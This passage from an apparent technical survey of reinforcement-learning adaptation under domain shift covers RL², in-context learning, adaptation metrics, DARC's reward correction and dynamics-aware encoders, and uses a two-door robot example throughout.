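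More exploration can help an agent adapt. Among eleven exploration methods, NoisyNets, which adds randomness to the network's weights, did well on both of Balloch's measures in the key environment. It was also among the best on a simulated walker whose thighs changed length.

Demonstrations partly avoid this problem because a person chooses what to show, but that choice still affects performance. DART's success rate at the medium camera shift ranged from 78% to 83% across three sets of five demonstrated tasks.

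A small sample can also contain accidental patterns that a model learns in place of the intended skill. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) reports an example from ten LIBERO tasks in which a robot picks up a named object. The object is at the centre of the scene in five tasks and at the top right in the other five. The experimenters replaced the ten instructions with two, one for each position, so that "pick up the cream cheese" was the instruction for any object at the centre. Four fine-tuned models still succeeded 86% to 99% of the time. When the target objects were anywhere else, all four failed every time. They had apparently learned the two positions rather than the names of the objects.

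This is also a reason to be cautious about the LIBERO camera results. Those tests move the camera but not the objects, so a model could do well by recovering a memorised position in the new view. DART's real-robot tests have a similar limitation because they used the same 12 object positions as training.

### Forgetting and the cost of trying

A policy that adapts to the target may get worse at the source. After DART, success with the original LIBERO camera fell from 96.9% to between 93.4% and 94.4%. Success fell more on the longest tasks, from 92.4% to about 85%.

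Performance in other targets can suffer more. After Kang and colleagues adapted their model to the large camera shift, its success rate under the small shift fell from 88.3% to 72.0%. A robot whose camera moves repeatedly could therefore perform worse than if it had never adapted. Combining the weight changes for all three positions into one model gave an average success rate of up to 75.7%, compared with 79.1% for three separate models.

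Methods that leave the original weights intact offer a simpler safeguard. An engineer can remove FLA's added matrices or reset AdaRL's change variables to recover the source policy exactly. But a person or another system has to detect that the agent is back in the source domain. Hansen and colleagues found that PAD's updates made almost no difference in the training environment, probably because the agent had already learned the self-supervised task well there.

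Adaptation can also cause damage before it improves the policy. MAML needs complete runs with a policy that has not yet adapted, so a robot might drop and break a cup while collecting the data it learns from. Demonstrations shift this risk to a person, who presumably makes fewer mistakes. PAD learns from actions the robot would have taken anyway.

Even so, each update during use changes the robot's next action before anyone knows whether the update helped. *VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping candidate updates separate from the policy that controls the robot and adopting one only if the robot's next observations support it. Updates can then be reversed, though this does not undo the robot's past actions. In experiments with Google's robot, the benefit depended on the task and the robot's body.

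## Where zero-shot ends and few-shot begins, and when adaptation pays

An agent can also adapt without updating its weights. It needs a memory, such as the internal state of a recurrent network, so that earlier events in a run can affect its next actions. For example, a robot that finds the named door locked and uses the other door from then on has adapted without being retrained.

Researchers disagree about what to call an agent that uses experience from after the environment changes but keeps its weights fixed. Kirk and colleagues accept this as zero-shot if the score is the return from a single run. Wibowo and colleagues count any use of experience from after the change as adaptation, even if the weights stay fixed. Sodhani, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning*, call their method "zero-shot adaptation". *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under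 Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, covers only agents with fixed weights and treats methods that update the weights as continual learning.

### Learning in the hidden state

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to do the adapting. At each step, the network receives the new state, its last action, the reward and a flag that marks the end of a run. It combines these with its hidden state, a list of numbers it carries forward.

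Training consists of short series of runs, with each series in a new, randomly drawn environment. The network keeps its hidden state between runs and resets it only when the environment changes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over the series. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as slow learning in the weights and fast learning in the hidden state. Nobody has to program the agent to explore, because exploring in the first run can earn more reward in later ones.

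In one experiment, Duan and colleagues trained an agent to find a target in small mazes using camera images, with two runs in each maze. They then tested it on new mazes for up to five runs. The table gives the average number of steps in successful runs.

| Run | Small mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 180.1 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 151.8 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 169.3 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 162.3 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 169.3 |

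In the small mazes, the second run was 25% shorter than the first, so the agent was using what it had found. It did not keep improving after the second run, the last one its training covered. It also sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. These results come from the best of several training attempts, which varied greatly in performance.

RL² compared best with hand-designed algorithms when experience was short. In small random MDPs, it collected a total reward of 156 over 10 runs, compared with 150 for the best hand-designed algorithm. Over 100 runs, it collected 1,914 and the best alternative 1,974. Duan and colleagues suggest that 10 runs are too few to estimate the whole environment, so it is better to stop exploring early, which RL² can learn to do.

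With 50 slot machines and 500 pulls, RL² earned 439, while the Gittins index, a near-optimal method for such problems, earned 464. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins choices, it matched them, so the network's memory does not seem to have limited RL² in longer problems. They conclude that the weak point was the reinforcement learning used to train the weights.

A policy with memory may not use it well in a new domain. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a learned learning algorithm fits its training environments and may generalise less well to others. If every sign in training named the open door, training would not have rewarded a recurrent robot for learning what to do after finding the named door locked.

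### Inferring the context from recent steps

Other methods use a separate encoder to estimate the hidden context from the last few steps, and the policy takes this estimate as an extra input. ZeUS, by Sodhani and colleagues, trains the encoder to place contexts close together when their rewards and dynamics are similar. AdaRL estimates a few change variables from 50 samples and also leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

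The theory behind ZeUS assumes that $k$ steps in a new environment are enough to identify the context, but whether they are depends on which steps the agent takes. Picking one door can reveal whether the sign names the open door or the locked one, but an agent that never steps on lava can't find out that the lava has become safe.

Sodhani and colleagues argue that fixed weights also prevent forgetting and let engineers verify the agent just once. They are right about the weights, but verification would have to cover what the policy does after every relevant history, which is harder than checking its response to single observations. They didn't attempt this.

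Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, tested how much memory helps in practice, using the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They trained agents on about 400 cars and held out the 100 or so with the most unusual features, such as mass, width and type of drive. Their method, SPARC, trains an expert policy that receives these features. At the same time, it trains a second network to estimate the expert's encoding of them from recent observations and actions. An older method, RMA, trains the expert first and the second network afterwards. The table gives the share of held-out cars that completed a lap.

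| Policy | Input at test time | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Observation | 95.2% | 81.9% | 100% |
| Plain history | Observation, history | 92.6% | 86.7% | 99.3% |
| RMA | Observation, history | 97.1% | 78.0% | 100% |
| SPARC | Observation, history | 98.1% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Oracle | Observation, true features | 90.9% | 89.6% | 85.3% |

Memory helped most on the Nürburgring, the longest track, but only with some training methods, and RMA did worse there than the policy without memory. On the short Catalunya track, the policy without memory already completed a lap with every car, and its laps were slightly faster than SPARC's. Each figure averages only three training runs, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

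Knowing the context helps only if the policy has learned how to use it. The oracle received the true features of each car but did worse than the policy without memory on two tracks. It had never trained with such unusual values, so it probably responded to them badly.

### Adapting through a prompt

Recent work groups many of these methods under the name in-context reinforcement learning. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a compact definition. The policy is $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$, where the context $C_t$ is the agent's record of its earlier states, actions and rewards. The record grows with every step while the weights $\theta$ stay fixed. (This is not the hidden context of a contextual MDP, which the agent is trying to infer.)

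With a language model, the record can be plain text. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) studies the simplest version, in which the prompt contains each earlier attempt followed by its reward. According to its subtitle, this is closer to in-context learning, where a model follows the pattern of examples in its prompt, than to reinforcement learning. In the example of the robot with two doors, a reinforcement learner should switch doors after an entry such as "took the named door, reward 0", while an imitator might take the named door again.

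Old records can also become misleading. If someone turns the sign back to normal halfway through a run, the early entries support the wrong door. The survey of non-stationary environments therefore lists forgetting as one of the agent's tasks, along with selecting, compressing and retrieving what it has recorded. According to the survey, an agent may never learn to discard old evidence if that evidence stayed valid throughout training.

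### Three facts instead of a label

There is no agreed boundary between "zero-shot" and "few-shot", so it would be clearer to state, for each experiment, what target data the agent used, whether its weights changed, and which trials or runs counted towards its score.

| Method | Target data | Weights changed? | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | None | No | Every run |
| SPARC | The current run so far | No | The same run |
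| RL² in small mazes | Two runs, with rewards | No | Both runs |
| PAD | Images and actions from the current run | Yes | The same run |
| MAML | Several runs, with rewards | Yes | Runs after the update |
| DART | Five demonstrations | Yes | Runs after the update |

SPARC and PAD both learn about the target domain during the run being evaluated, but only PAD changes its weights. RL² and MAML both use rewards from complete runs, but RL² is also scored on the reward it collects while exploring.

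Checking only whether a system's weights change can miss some lasting changes. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes adaptation in the current context, in the network's parameters, and in an external artefact that the system keeps. A robot that writes notes to a file and reads them a week later has changed in a lasting way, even though its weights are the same.

The scoring rule affects what the agent should do. Beck and colleagues put this into the training objective. If the agent has $n$ runs in an environment and the first $K$ are free, it should maximise

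$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=K+1}^{n} G_i\right]$$

where $G_i$ is the return of run $i$. With $K = 0$, every mistake counts, so the agent has to balance learning against earning. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how free runs instead produce separate phases of exploration and exploitation. Free runs encourage risks, which Beck and colleagues note can still waste resources when they go wrong.

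### What the first trial is worth

We can use the robot with two doors to calculate when memory helps. In change C, the sign indicates the locked door. Suppose that the robot assigns probability $q$ to this change and that the sign keeps the same meaning for all $H$ trials of a run.

A robot with a fixed rule can do no better than follow the more likely meaning, so its average reward per trial is $\max(q, 1-q)$. A robot with memory makes the same first pick, but then knows what the sign means and is right in the other $H-1$ trials. Its average is

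$$\frac{\max(q, 1-q) + H - 1}{H}$$

| Probability of inversion, $q$ | Trials, $H$ | Fixed rule | Learns from first trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Over a whole run, memory adds $\min(q, 1-q) \times (H-1)$ points on average. The gain is large when the robot is uncertain and has many trials left, and zero when there is only one trial.

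Memory also reduces the trade-off that worst-case optimisation produced. The most robust robot without memory ignores the sign and earns half of the points in either domain. A robot with memory can choose at random on the first trial, then use the outcome to make every later pick. Over ten trials, it earns 95% of the points on average, whether or not the sign is inverted.

All of this assumes that a wrong pick loses one point. If a wrong door ends the run, the robot with memory never gets to use what it has learned. Both robots then earn $H$ points if their first guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, so the gain disappears. If a wrong door instead traps the robot for the next $L$ trials, the gain is $\min(q, 1-q) \times (H - 1 - L)$ for any $L$ up to $H-1$. With $q = 0.5$ and ten trials, that is 4.5 points for $L = 0$ and 2.5 for $L = 4$.

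A free practice run would restore the gain even if a wrong door ends the run, provided the sign still means the same thing afterward and the robot remembers what it learned. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead limits the damage, by training agents to learn by trial and error with fixed weights while keeping a separate safety cost within a budget. But if $q = 0.5$ and the robot has no other information, its first pick has a 50% chance of being wrong whatever the budget, so a robot that must never open a wrong door can't learn by trying.

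In changes A and B, a robot that reads the sign correctly already earns $H$ and has nothing to gain from memory. If its encoder can't tell the two words apart in the new colour, memory doesn't help much either, because the policy has nothing to connect to the rewards, so the encoder has to change. Memory would help if the encoder could still tell the words apart and the robot only had to learn which was which.

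### Why a single test run can require adaptation

The calculation for change C is a small case of a general argument in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021). After training, an agent usually can't tell exactly how the test environment behaves, because several environments would fit its training data. To the agent, which environment it is in is therefore a hidden part of the state, even if every observation is perfectly clear. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge).

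Each run of this POMDP begins by drawing an environment $M$ from the distribution $P(M \mid D)$, which describes what the agent should believe after seeing the training data $D$. The agent then spends the whole run in $M$ without being told which environment it is. The value of a policy is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

If the beliefs come from a correct prior, a policy's expected return in the POMDP equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy for a single test run is the best policy for the POMDP. Such policies generally need memory, because each step of the run contains evidence about $M$. An adaptive policy can therefore be optimal even under strictly zero-shot evaluation.

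Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with an image classifier that keeps guessing until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. Suppose an image has three possible labels, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the limit is 20 guesses. A policy that always gives the most likely label averages 8 mistakes, because in 40% of cases it repeats the same wrong answer 20 times. A policy that rules out each failed guess averages 0.5 mistakes. The best policy without memory chooses labels at random, in proportion to the square roots of their probabilities, and averages about 1.7. In their experiment with pictures of clothing, standard DQN learned to repeat its first guess. It performed as well in training as versions that guessed randomly after a mistake or worked by elimination, but did worse than both on new pictures.

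Their other example shows that the best policy at test time may look inferior in every training environment. A robotic zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a map. In the training zoos it has learned to read every map perfectly, so standard training favours the map. If it can read only 90% of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows is better there.

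The exception is when one policy is optimal in every environment the agent considers possible, so the agent can ignore its uncertainty. This is the case in changes A and B for a robot that reads signs correctly. The exception is narrow because a policy can be optimal in many of the possible environments and still do badly on average, as Ghosh and colleagues prove.

The argument depends heavily on the prior. If a robot's prior gives inverted signs zero probability, then $q = 0$ and the robot calculates that memory has no value. The theory explains how to handle uncertainty about the target, but designers still have to decide which targets are possible.

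Ghosh and colleagues also turned the idea into a training method, LEEP. It trains four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours, so it acts more randomly where they disagree. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat PPO on new levels of three Procgen games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO's performance on new levels fell below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

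These results support accounting for uncertainty during training, but they are not evidence that memory helps, because LEEP's policies use only the current observation. They also do not involve a domain shift, since Procgen's training and test levels come from the same distribution.

### Measuring the drop and the recovery

A single average return can't show whether an agent coped with a change at once or recovered later. Balloch and colleagues therefore built three other measures into NovGrid alongside adaptive efficiency, the number of steps until performance settles:

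- Resilience is the performance of the old policy in the new environment, before any adaptation, minus that of a random agent.
- One-shot performance is the agent's performance after one run in the new environment.
- Asymptotic performance is the final level, again relative to a random agent.

A PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps in a small grid with one door and two keys. Then the key that opened the door stopped working and the other key began to work. Resilience was 0.0531, and a random agent earned nothing in this environment, so the old policy had become almost useless. One-shot performance was 0.22, and the reward settled at about 0.8 after roughly 300,000 more steps. The first 500,000 steps contained just under 2,000 runs, so recovery took around 1,200 runs if the average length stayed the same.

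Balloch and colleagues see some promise in the one-shot figure, but it describes one agent after one update, so it is hard to know how much it means. The time PPO took to learn that it needed the other key is more striking. PPO received no help beyond its usual rewards, and they present its performance as a lower bound for agents designed to adapt.

Resilience becomes ambiguous for a policy with memory. Suppose two robots have learned to take whichever of two doors a sign names, and the sign now names the wrong one. Choosing at random would be right half of the time. The robot with a fixed rule is always wrong, so its resilience is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 per trial. The robot with memory gets the first of ten trials wrong and the rest right, so its resilience is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, although the measure is supposed to exclude adaptation. Reporting the first trial separately would show that both robots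 made the same initial mistake.

Wibowo and colleagues measure the immediate impact as the difference between the last result before a change and the first one after it. They then record the lowest performance, the final level and the recovery time, and combine several of these into a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\, Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T}{W}\,(1 - \Delta)(1 - Z_{\text{end}})}$$

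Here $Z_{\text{end}}$ is performance at the end of a window of length $W$, $T$ is the recovery time and $\Delta$ is the rise in performance from its lowest point to the end. $Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average performance after the change, shifted partway towards the average before the change. A slow recovery lowers the score most when the agent also ends with low performance.

They applied the score to their grid-world experiments, in which three algorithms kept learning for 150 runs after one of five changes. Each figure is an average over five training attempts.

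| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation mechanism | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

DQN recovered best from the change in transition dynamics, where the obstacles began to move. Its success rate fell from 96% to a low of 66% and ended at 91%. PPO recovered worst, falling from 73% to 29% and ending at 40%. But results varied widely between attempts, and several differences in the table are small compared with that variation, perhaps including the one between A2C and PPO for this change. PPO had the highest score of the three when the observation mechanism changed, so testing only one kind of change could have made either DQN or PPO look best.

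The separate measures can also mislead. PPO's average recovery time after the obstacles began to move was 84 runs, shorter than DQN's 91, even though PPO ended at less than half of DQN's success rate. Recovery time is 0 for an attempt that never falls below its earlier average, however low that was, and 150 for one that never recovers, so the average can hide very different outcomes. Recovery was defined as reaching a 90% success rate, which PPO had not reached on average even before the change.

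Each success rate in these experiments is a moving average over 50 runs, so one new run can change it by at most 0.02. The immediate impact, which ranges from −0.020 to 0.004, would therefore look small even if the changes did serious harm at first. To find out how well an agent copes before it adapts, an evaluator would need to freeze the policy and run it many times in the new environment, resetting its memory before each run.

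The combined score also favours agents that did well before the change. After the shift in observations, DQN succeeded 44% of the time and A2C 56%, but their values of $Z_{\text{final}}$ were almost identical (0.644 and 0.643) because DQN had started from a higher level. That may be reasonable in a study of learning algorithms, but someone choosing a robot for a building where the change has already happened would care more about the success rates after the shift.

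## When the dynamics change: the same observations, different consequences

The transition dynamics change when the same action in the same state leads to different next states, or to the same ones with different probabilities:

$$P_S(s' \mid s, a) \neq P_T(s' \mid s, a) \quad \text{for some } s \text{ and } a$$

Ice or a worn motor changes a robot's dynamics, but its states, actions, rewards and observation mechanism can all stay the same. In that case, the robot's first observation looks normal, and it can detect the change only by acting.

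Change C in the two-door example is an extreme case. The sign still reads "left" half of the time, but the door it names is now the locked one. Since $p_S(x) = p_T(x)$ for the signs, C fails the second condition of the narrow definition of domain shift. Yet a robot that reads signs correctly keeps its full return of $H$ under A and B, while its return falls to 0 under C.

Matching observations across domains can neither detect nor repair C, because the signs already match. The robot can detect the change only if its inputs include its rewards. If it also has memory, it could then recover from C after a single mistake.

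### A fault in the sign or in the lock

Whether C counts as a change in dynamics depends on how we define the state. The robot's experience is the same under all three descriptions below.

| The state consists of | What C changes |
|---|---|
| The position of the open door | The observation mechanism: the sign now names the wrong door |
| The word on the sign | The result of picking a door |
| Both | Which states occur: "left" now goes with an open right door |

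In the first description, the sign is faulty, much like the mirrored camera, while in the second, the locks are faulty. If picking a door only earns a point, faulty locks change the reward, but if the open door leads somewhere, they change the transitions. The original set-up of the example uses the third description. If the features are these full states, C meets the narrow definition, because no state from the source occurs in the target. But the robot cannot see the full state, so meeting the definition is little help to it.

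An engineer could repair the system by repainting the signs or by rewiring the locks. The robot's data fit a fault in the signs and a fault in the locks equally well. From here on, I will treat C as a fault in the locks and assume that the doors lead somewhere.

### When the change shows up in the observations

A change in dynamics usually also alters the visitation distribution, as when the slippery floor kept a robot out of the kitchen. Change C can do the same. Suppose a building has ten rooms in a row, each with its own wallpaper, a sign and two doors. One door leads to the next room, and the other is locked, so trying it leaves the robot where it is. In the source domain, a robot that follows the signs for ten steps spends one step in each room. After change C, it spends all ten steps in the first room. Its camera images now come from one room instead of ten, so this is also a shift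 in the narrow sense, although its first image is unchanged.

A monitor that compares images would detect this, but matching the features would not fix the problem. To make the two feature distributions equal, an encoder would have to discard the information about which room the robot is in, and the robot would keep choosing locked doors.

Comparing successive states can also fail to detect the change. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) built a grid world in which "up" and "down" had swapped effects in one state of the target domain. They collected data with a policy that chose actions uniformly at random. Because it chose up as often as down, $p(s' \mid s)$ was identical in both domains, even though $p(s' \mid s, a)$ differed. MATL, an older method that compares the domains without using the action, never succeeded in this grid. Their method,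 which includes the action, succeeded in 80% of trials.

### How a small error grows

Most changes are less drastic than swapped directions. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how much difference a small one can make to a fixed policy. Suppose the source and target differ only in their transitions and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose also that, for every state and action, the two domains' probabilities for any event at the next step differ by at most $\epsilon$. Then over $H$ steps without discounting,

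$$\left|J_S(\pi) - J_T(\pi)\right| \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[1 - (1-\epsilon)^t\right] \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon\, H(H-1)}{2}$$

To see why, we can run the policy in both domains, using the same random draws wherever possible. While the two runs are identical, they make the same next transition with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, so they are still identical after $t$ transitions with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^t$. Until they diverge, they earn the same rewards, and afterwards their rewards can differ by at most 1 per step.

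| Steps $H$ | Largest loss, $\epsilon = 0.001$ | Largest loss, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Loss as share of maximum return, $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 50 | 1.2 | 10.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 36.6 | 37% |
| 200 | 18.6 | 113.4 | 57% |

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, doubling the run from 50 to 100 steps multiplies the possible loss by about 3.5. Imitation learning has the same pattern, but here the deviations come from the environment, not from new errors by the policy. With discounting and no fixed end, the loss is at most $\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is 9.9 out of a maximum return of 100.

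The figures in the table are exact for a robot that earns one point for each step it stays on a ledge. It never slips in the source, but in the target it slips with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and can't climb back. A robot that can recover from a slip loses far less. The lemma also gives no useful guarantee for change C, where a door that always opened now never does, because $\epsilon = 1$ and the bound doesn't rule out losing almost all the reward.

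The two runs can diverge only at transitions that the policy makes. A slippery floor doesn't affect a robot that never enters the room. So if a task can be done in several ways, an agent may be able to choose one that avoids the changed transitions.

### Correcting the reward

Eysenbach and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers). It suits cases where practice in the source is cheap and experience in the target is scarce. The two domains must share their states, actions, rewards and starting points. DARC trains the policy in the source domain but changes the reward so that the agent avoids transitions that would be unlikely in the target. The correction for a transition is

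$$\Delta r(s, a, s') = \log P_T(s' \mid s, a) - \log P_S(s' \mid s, a)$$

The reward correction $\Delta r$ is zero where the domains agree and negative for a transition that is more likely in the source than in the target. The agent maximises the sum of $r + \Delta r$, plus a bonus for keeping its actions random.

Neither transition probability is known, but DARC doesn't need to learn them separately. It trains two classifiers to guess which domain some data came from. One sees the whole transition $(s, a, s')$ and the other sees only $(s, a)$. By Bayes' rule,

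$$\Delta r = \log \frac{p(\text{target} \mid s, a, s')}{p(\text{source} \mid s, a, s')} - \log \frac{p(\text{target} \mid s, a)}{p(\text{source} \mid s, a)}$$

Suppose a robot has tried to step forward from the same spot 1,000 times in the source, succeeding 900 times, and 100 times in the target, succeeding 30 times. Given a successful step, the odds that it came from the target are 30 to 900, or 1 to 30. Given only the attempt, they are 100 to 1,000, or 1 to 10. Dividing the first odds by the second gives 1/3, the ratio of the success rates, 30% and 90%. The correction is therefore $\log(1/3) = -1.1$. The first classifier alone would have given $-3.4$, mostly because there are more source data. In the experiments, DARC did considerably worse with only one classifier.

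The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the source and, one time in ten, in the target as well.
2. Update both classifiers on the stored transitions, adding noise to their inputs so that they don't memorise the few target examples.
3. Add the estimated $\Delta r$ to the rewards of the source transitions.
4. Improve the policy on the source transitions with these corrected rewards.

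Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots that had a disabled joint only in the target, and on a runner whose path backwards was blocked only in the target. On three of these four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final performance of an agent trained in the target, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. Ordinary fine-tuning did about as well as DARC on two of the four. In another test, a fall ended a humanoid's run in the target but had no consequence in the source. Although the task reward was zero, the humanoid trained with DARC learned to stay on its feet for nearly the whole run, because continuing after a fall was a transition that the target didn't allow.

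The same ratio can select source data instead of changing rewards, by giving each source transition a weight of $P_T/P_S$ so that transitions that would be rare in the target hardly count. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this and it performed poorly. Such weights are often unstable because a transition that is 100 times more likely in the target counts 100 times as much, whereas DARC would add only $\log 100 = 4.6$ to its reward.

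### Where the correction breaks down

DARC assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source. Otherwise the best behaviour in the target may be impossible to practise in the source. DARC still worked on the blocked runner, which violated this assumption slightly because it could bounce off the obstacle only in the target.

The performance guarantee also assumes that the best policy for the target does reasonably well in the source. If that policy's returns in the two domains differ by at most $g$, the theorem guarantees that DARC's return in the target is within $2g$ of the best possible. Returns here include the bonus for randomness.

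Change C violates both assumptions. In the source, a named door has zero probability of staying shut, and an unnamed door has zero probability of opening. Whichever door the robot picks while practising in the source, the result is impossible in the target, so the correction is minus infinity.

Making the locks slightly random keeps the corrections finite, but the problem remains. Suppose the named door opens 90% of the time in the source and the other door opens 10% of the time, and the target reverses these figures. In the source, the correction is $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.2$ when the likelier door opens and $+2.2$ when the other one does, so it averages $-1.76$ whichever door is named.

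| Door | Average reward in source | Average correction | Total | Average reward in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 0.9 | −1.76 | −0.86 | 0.1 |
| Other | 0.1 | −1.76 | −1.66 | 0.9 |

The penalties cancel out when the agent compares the doors, so it still prefers the named door, which is the wrong one in the target. DARC can steer a robot around a change, but here the agent can't avoid it. In the earlier grid, only one state had swapped directions, so the agent may have been able to avoid it or pass through it only briefly.

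Eysenbach and colleagues describe much the same limits. They found that DARC worked best on tasks with many solutions in the source domain, some of which don't work in the target, and they say its main limitation is that it needs sufficiently random source dynamics. A robot with a broken joint can often move another way, but one whose controls have been reversed has to learn the new controls.

### Models that average incompatible futures

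DARC needs experience from one particular target. Another approach is to train on many dynamics and hope that the policy can handle new ones. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from recordings without rewards and receive a task only at test time. It shows that training them on many dynamics can fail even with plenty of varied data.

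Such an agent prepares for unknown tasks by learning where each policy leads. Its model estimates the successor measure, the discounted time that policy $\pi$ will spend in a set of states $X$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$M^\pi(s, a, X) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} \in X \mid s, a, \pi)$$

Once the agent is given a reward function, it multiplies each state's reward by the time it expects to spend there after taking an action. The sum over all states is the value of that action, so the agent can choose well without more training.

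But $M^\pi$ depends on the dynamics. If the recordings come from several environments and aren't labeled by environment, the model learns an average. Suppose half of the recordings come from a building with accurate signs and half from one with inverted signs. In the averaged model, either door leads to the next room half of the time, so the agent has no reason to prefer one, even though the signs perfectly predict the correct door within each half of the data. Bobrin and colleagues found this kind of interference in a grid whose walls and doors moved between runs. A model trained on a single layout was mostly consistent about the right action, but one trained on a mixture was not.

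Their remedy is an encoder that maps a short series of transitions from the current environment to a vector $h$ describing its dynamics. The model of the future takes $h$ as an extra input. A second version also keeps the policies for different dynamics in separate regions of the model's policy space. They trained on 30 sets of dynamics and tested on 20 new ones in two environments, a grid of rooms and a point moving through a maze. In a third, a four-legged robot in changing wind, they trained on 16 and tested on 4. The best returns were up to twice those of earlier methods.

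Bobrin and colleagues call this zero-shot because the weights don't change and the agent observes no rewards. But the method does need target data, which someone has to collect by first running an exploratory policy in the new environment, and the transitions have to be informative. In the building with inverted signs, a recording in which the robot never touches a door would be useless.

### Telling lasting facts from passing ones

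An encoder can also learn the wrong things from recent experience. Researchers often train it through a second network that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the encoder's output. If the encoder reads the last few steps, its output can improve the prediction by encoding a leg's current acceleration, which doesn't indicate whether gravity is high or the leg is short.

In *DADP*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this by having the encoder read steps from a different run in the same domain during training. A leg's momentary acceleration in another run doesn't help with the prediction, so only properties that stay the same across runs, such as gravity, are worth encoding. They then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the training domain from the encoder's output. For a simulated two-legged walker, its accuracy rose from 27.9% with the most recent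 steps to 99.3% with steps from another run. For a one-legged hopper, it rose only from 9.0% to 26.4%, probably because the hopper's domains differed only in friction and damping and called for similar movements.

The policy generates each action by diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. DADP uses the encoder's output to shift the starting noise, so the starting point depends on the domain. Wang and colleagues trained DADP on recordings from 25 domains per robot and compared it with Meta-DT, an earlier method based on a sequence model. Each policy had to collect its own context while running. The table gives average returns over five training runs.

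| Robot | Expert, training domains | DADP, training domains | DADP, new domains within the training range | DADP, outside the range | Meta-DT, outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,575 | 3,978 | 3,001 | 3,371 | 2,776 |
| Walker2d | 7,101 | 3,999 | 2,834 | 2,197 | 954 |
| Ant | 3,598 | 3,052 | 3,485 | 1,903 | 1,498 |
| Hopper | 1,555 | 1,631 | 1,686 | 1,271 | 1,070 |

DADP beat Meta-DT outside the training range on all four robots, though Meta-DT's results on Ant varied so much between attempts that the difference there could be chance. Within the range, Meta-DT was slightly ahead on HalfCheetah (3,174). We should be careful when comparing columns, because a robot with short legs may be unable to run as fast as one with long legs, however good its policy is. HalfCheetah did better outside the range than within it, so the domains outside it may have been easier.

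The encoder also contributes less to the lead on Walker2d than it appears to. In a separate comparison in new domains within the range, DADP scored 3,015 and a diffusion policy with no domain representation scored 2,852. Giving that policy the encoder's output as an ordinary input lowered its score to 1,813. The encoder helped more on HalfCheetah, raising the score from 2,496 to 3,055.

DADP assumes that the dynamics stay the same throughout a run. Wang and colleagues report that it still performed well when friction varied during a run, since the encoder keeps updating its estimate, but they leave training for such cases to future work.

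### Reversed controls

In robotics, the change most similar to change C is actuator inversion, where the same motor command has the opposite effect. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* introduces a benchmark for it that also includes swapped control channels and ordinary changes in mass, length or gravity.

The benchmark distinguishes overlapping from non-overlapping environments. In overlapping ones, a single policy without memory can do well in every context. For example, one way of walking may work under a range of gravities. In non-overlapping ones, no such policy exists, because an action that is right in one context is wrong in another. Averaging actions across contexts is harmless in overlapping environments but fails badly in non-overlapping ones, where the average of pushing left and pushing right is not pushing at all.

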